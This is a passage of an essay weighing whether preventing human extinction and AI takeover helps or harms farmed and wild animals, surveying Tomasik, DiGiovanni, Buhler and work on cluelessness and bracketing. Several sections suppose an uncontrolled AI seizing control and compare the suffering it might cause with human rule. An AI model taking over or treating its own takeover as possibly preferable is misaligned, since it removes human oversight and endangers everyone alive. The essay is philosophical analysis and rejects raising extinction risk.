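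He also argued that a good future might be harder to achieve than a bad one. Many people who want humanity to spread through space value things such as freedom, real relationships and knowledge as well as pleasure. If a good future required five such things and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being present, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of getting all five. Intense pain alone can make a future terrible. But people who value several things usually think a world with four of the five is still quite good, so this argument is much weaker for them.

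DiGiovanni considered wild animals one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, because people might agree to keep wildlife out of space and use biotechnology to help the animals on Earth. He didn't expect this to happen by default, given how many people oppose intervening in nature. He supposed there was a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. That adds one Earth of expected suffering, just enough to cancel the benefit of helping Earth's wild animals if that were certain to succeed. Since it is far from certain, on his assumptions even this small chance would make human survival worse for wild animals than extinction.

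The two sides also disagreed about rescuing suffering creatures elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had estimated that humanity would relieve more suffering than it caused. They assumed, without data, that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse as to opposite ones. DiGiovanni, also without data, thought the ratio should be at most ten, and found that this reversed their result.

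He concluded that preventing extinction is not robustly good and that other work to improve the distant future is more promising. He also expected a future with humans in space to be bad on strongly suffering-focused views, though perhaps not worse than the alternatives.

### If someone else settles space

Whether human settlement is bad matters less if someone else would settle space instead. Tomasik gave an example in which settlement by compassionate humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and settlement by aliens would cause one unit. If compassionate humans were sure to stay in charge, their survival would reduce suffering as long as aliens had more than a 50 per cent chance of taking humanity's place.

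But humans might lose control anyway, to a rogue AI or to ruthless competition. If there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and the result is as bad as settlement by aliens, the average harm from a surviving humanity rises to 0.75 times the harm from alien settlement. Survival then reduces suffering only if the chance of aliens coming is above 75 per cent. Tomasik doubted that anyone could justify such a high figure.

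An AI takeover differs from other extinction risks because the AI that replaced humans would already exist. If that AI would almost certainly settle space, human survival would be an improvement as long as humans caused less suffering than the AI. Tomasik thought that even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would need scientists, engineers and factory robots that might be able to suffer, and that it might experiment on sentient creatures. He expected some such AIs to cause much more suffering than an AI with humane values, and others to cause less. DiGiovanni guessed, very tentatively, that an uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

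So the argument that led Brauner and Grosse-Holz to see human survival more favorably could also count against it. An AI indifferent to living things would have little reason to create forests, but it might run vast numbers of digital workers. People might treat digital workers better but still want forests.

### Buhler's case for not knowing

In March 2026, Jim Buhler, who writes about animal ethics and deep uncertainty, argued that nobody has good reason to believe that reducing the risk from AI is good for animals.

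He began with farms. Large-scale animal farming would almost certainly not exist without people in charge, so keeping them in charge prolongs it. Even if they later abolished farming, animals would suffer in the meantime. For survival to be good for animals as a whole, it must therefore help wild animals, and help them enough to make up for the farms. Buhler discussed four ways it could help:

- People might create large numbers of wild animals with good lives. He knew of nobody who expects this, because people who set out to create happy beings would almost certainly choose humans or digital minds.
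- People might preserve wildlife that an AI would destroy. This helps only if wild lives are good, which nobody has shown.
- People might deliberately improve animals' lives in nature. They would need the motivation, the ability to coordinate and enough knowledge to avoid making things worse. They would also have to make up for harm they did by accident, for example with pesticides or underwater noise.
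- People might reduce the number of wild animals by accident, which helps only if wild lives are bad. Buhler considered this the most popular argument.

The second and fourth arguments cannot both be right, because one requires wild lives to be good and the other requires them to be bad. Buhler criticised Adelstein's 65 per cent confidence that people reduce wild animal suffering, asking why that figure was more reasonable than 37 per cent, which would give the opposite answer.

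He also warned against assuming that wild animals must outweigh farmed ones because there are more of them. The comparison depends on how much difference people make to each group. A takeover that ended farming would help every animal that would otherwise have lived on a farm, whereas even a very successful programme for wild animals might help only a small share of them.

That point is strongest if farming continues for a long time. Suppose farmed animals suffer 100 units a year for another century, while wild animals suffer 100,000 units every year. If people permanently reduced wild animal suffering by 0.1 per cent, they would prevent 100 units a year, which would match the total harm from farming after 100 years and exceed it from then on. If farming never ended, the same reduction would only offset the harm from farming. Farming might also grow. Buhler thinks that farms for fish, shrimp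 and insects could flourish even in a society that cared deeply about animals.

His claim that survival prolongs farming depends on the kind of takeover. Buhler considered it very unlikely that an AI would preserve farming on a large scale after a takeover, because it would have no particular reason to. That seems right for an AI that seizes control to pursue its own goals, but less so for one that gradually takes over an economy that already includes farms.

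Buhler wanted people to suspend judgement about how preventing an AI takeover would affect animals, and to stop claiming that AI safety clearly helps every sentient being. He didn't conclude that preventing a takeover is bad. He accepted that people could still support it for the sake of humans, but thought they should then admit that they were prioritising humans or leaving some effects out.

### Replies to the agnostics

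Michael Dickens and Shaïman Thürler, among others, have argued that AI safety could benefit animals overall. The basic argument is that people have at least some concern for animals and will soon have far more power to help them, whereas an AI with an arbitrary goal would have that power but no concern for animals. If people remain in charge, advocates can still appeal to them, and concern for animals can spread.

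This is a good reason to expect more deliberate help under human control, but an AI could also end wild animals' suffering by killing them. In the table's starting case, people had a 50 per cent chance of relieving the suffering on Earth, and the AI had a 60 per cent chance of ending the animals' lives. To prefer human control for the animals' sake, one has to think that their lives are or could become worth living, that the AI would probably leave them as they are, or that the AI would create many more suffering creatures.

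Dickens also distinguishes between kinds of alignment research. Teaching an AI to do whatever its users want at the moment would probably do little for animals, since most users don't ask it to help animals. Teaching it to respect the preferences of other beings might do much more. He recommends funding work on making AI go well for animals alongside efforts to persuade governments to act on extinction risk. Buhler's argument is about the effects of survival itself, so it applies less to a project that would also change what survivors and their machines do.

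A more general reply is that people often have to make decisions with poor evidence, and a rough estimate may be better than none. A doctor may be unable to say exactly why she puts a patient's chances at 65 per cent and still be right more often than not. Buhler and DiGiovanni respond that a doctor finds out what happens to her patients and can learn from her mistakes, while nobody has learned how a forecast about the next billion years turned out. I think they are right to distrust precise numbers here, but that doesn't make every consideration worthless. People have vaccinated foxes against rabies, for example, and that is some evidence, even if nobody can say how much.

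### When nobody can tell

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean uncertainty so deep that there is no good ground for calling an act good or bad overall. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) represent this uncertainty with a range of probabilities, and they count one option as better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range and better under at least one.

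Their example is a choice between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, which is worth 10, and the other grants a wish to a sick child, which is worth 1. Saving lives may also increase the population and use up resources. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 30 per cent if the donor chooses the wish, and anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if the donor chooses the malaria charity. The wish is then worth 6 in total and the malaria donation between −60 and +15, so neither option is better.

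The wild-animal comparison has the same structure. Suppose an AI takeover would leave nature alone, and people have a 50 per cent chance of ending wild animal suffering on Earth. If their chance of creating 100 new biospheres could be anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the expected effect of human control might range from removing 0.4 Earths' worth of suffering to adding 4.5. If the expected effect were exactly zero, the benefit to humans would decide the matter, but with a range this wide, the effect on animals could outweigh it.

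Most people would choose the malaria charity anyway. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this choice with "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They describe two versions of bracketing.

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. This excludes the future generations, so the malaria charity comes out better. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better, and chooses that option if it is the same for all of these groups.

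Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can favour an option that is certain to produce less good. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bob or Cara. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cara would have got nothing under A. If nobody has any idea which of them would benefit, it is unclear which option is better for Bob or which is better for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out of the comparison and ranks A higher because A is better for Ann, even though B is certain to produce 20 units and A only 11.

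Impartial Partially (2026) accepts this result in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. On this view, Ann has a definite complaint if the donor chooses B, but neither Bob nor Cara has one if the donor chooses A. Most people concerned with total welfare will find it hard to give up nine units for that reason.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future. That wouldn't necessarily count against AI safety. If AI could take over within years or decades, preventing it would protect people alive now, and for most of them survival is clearly better.

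But even if we set wild animals aside, the calculation still includes farmed animals, and on Buhler's argument human survival is clearly bad for them. In 2018 Brauner and Grosse-Holz counted three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. Whether humans outweigh these animals depends on how much weight each creature gets, and changing those weights reversed the result of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model.

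### Which effects may people ignore?

A donor who could freely choose which effects to set aside could justify almost anything. Buhler asks why anyone should count effects on humans but set aside effects on all other animals. They could just as well count effects on farmed animals and set aside those on humans and wild animals, and then AI safety would look bad.

DiGiovanni, one of the four people who proposed bracketing, raised a similar problem in 2025. As Impartial Partially quotes him, a donor might be confident that a malaria donation saves lives and clueless about its other effects, which favours donating. But the donor could equally be confident that the donation raises existential risk, and so slightly lowers the chance of some future with an astronomical number of happy lives. Setting everything else aside would then count against donating.

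Impartial Partially answers that individuals are the natural units. The donor must consider everything that might happen to a person before deciding whether to leave that person out, so the donor can't select only the convenient effects. This works fairly well for people and animals alive today, but the non-identity problem returns in the distant future, because survival and takeover would lead to almost entirely different sets of creatures being born.

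Kollin and colleagues suggest applying bracketing to regions of space and time instead of individuals. In comments on the idea, Buhler imagines a crystal ball that happens to show one prison cell in Argentina. The cell will be full of starving people if someone decides one way and empty if they decide the other. If the effects were clear only in that cell, bracketing would make the decision depend on it alone, even though the choice would also change countless other places.

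He is also unsure whether people should follow bracketing even if it had no such problems. He imagines a friend who offers you 20 dollars if you agree to share her business's profits or losses. Your share could be anything from a 1,000 dollar loss to a 1,000 dollar gain, and you have no idea which is more likely. Alternatively, she will give you one dollar unconditionally. Under bracketing, you should ignore the business and take the 20 dollars, but many people would feel safer taking the one dollar.

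For AI safety, the 20 dollars might stand for the lives of people alive today, and the business for the effect on animals over the next billion years. Those lives are a very strong reason to act. Refusing to act also affects the animals in ways nobody can predict, so there may be no equivalent of the safe dollar. Still, bracketing is too new and too disputed to show that people may ignore the animals.

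Another way to deal with the uncertainty is to hedge by supporting both AI safety and work that makes the future better for animals. Buhler replies that nobody knows how much work for animals would compensate for the possible harm. He is right if the aim is to guarantee that animals are better off overall. But someone who only wants to reduce the danger doesn't need to know the amount, since any reduction in the chance of spreading wildlife is an improvement.

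### Why pessimists don't want extinction

Neither Tomasik nor DiGiovanni recommends raising the risk of human extinction, even though both give priority to preventing suffering. If human survival might be bad overall, it may seem that someone should try to end it, and the arguments that extinction could be morally desirable are serious enough that Qureshi and Wiblin discussed them in part of a podcast episode recorded in December 2025.

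The most obvious reason not to help cause human extinction is that it would mean helping to kill eight billion people. Most moral views that include rules against harming others forbid this, whatever the long-term consequences. DiGiovanni points out that the same views don't require everyone to work on preventing extinction. Someone may choose to spend their career preventing suffering instead, just as a person may support one good charity and not another.

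Raising the risk of extinction would also be a terrible way to reduce suffering. A person who weakened AI safety hoping for an empty universe might instead get an AI that filled it with suffering digital minds. Trying to end humanity by other means would more likely cause a partial disaster than extinction, and DiGiovanni warns that such catastrophes could make later societies less cooperative and less humane.

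Tomasik emphasises cooperation because most people want humanity to survive, and many want it to spread into space. A small group that fought them would almost certainly lose, and would turn everyone else against concern about suffering. He compares the situation to a repeated game in which two players can each cooperate or cheat. In well-known computer tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never cheated first. He therefore wants people who fear space settlement to accept it in exchange for safeguards, such as an agreement not to spread wildlife.

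Compromise would also prevent more suffering on average. If settlement would cause 100 units of suffering, a campaign with a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping it would prevent an average of 0.1 units. A campaign with a 10 per cent chance of persuading settlers to prevent a fifth of the suffering would prevent an average of two units, 20 times as much, and would make far fewer enemies.

Moral uncertainty also supports preventing human extinction. Even Tomasik's estimate leaves a 30 per cent chance that settlement wouldn't increase suffering, and he thought he might change his mind about what counts as suffering. If humans survive, they can stop spreading wildlife if they decide it is wrong, whereas extinction can't be undone.

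This benefit of keeping options open is small. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, and found that the option to decide later against settling space added only 0.07. The people most likely to decide against settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would ignore the option. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, reaches the same conclusion. Buhler adds that relying on option value assumes that future people will use it well. Option value is therefore a modest reason to fund extinction prevention, though a stronger reason to avoid causing something irreversible.

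The remaining reason is that people can try to improve the future if humanity survives. Bentham's Bulldog thinks more expected value will be lost through moral mistakes, such as ignoring wild animals and digital minds, than through extinction. This claim about priorities is compatible with believing that extinction would be a disaster.

In *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, Xia (2025) gives an example with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of a mediocre future that is all right for humans but bad for animals. The catastrophe would have to be more than 18 times as bad as the mediocre future to matter more. If the chances were 25 and 70 per cent respectively, it would have to be only about three times as bad. The comparison leaves out how easily people could change either outcome, and it may be harder to improve a civilisation's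 values than to make a particular AI safer.

The two kinds of work can also support each other. In the table's starting case, human control leads to 1.1 Earths more suffering than a takeover. If safeguards cut people's chance of spreading wildlife from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the gap would shrink to 0.2 Earths. If they also raised the chance of ending the suffering on Earth from 50 to 80 per cent, human control would lead to 0.1 Earths less suffering than a takeover.
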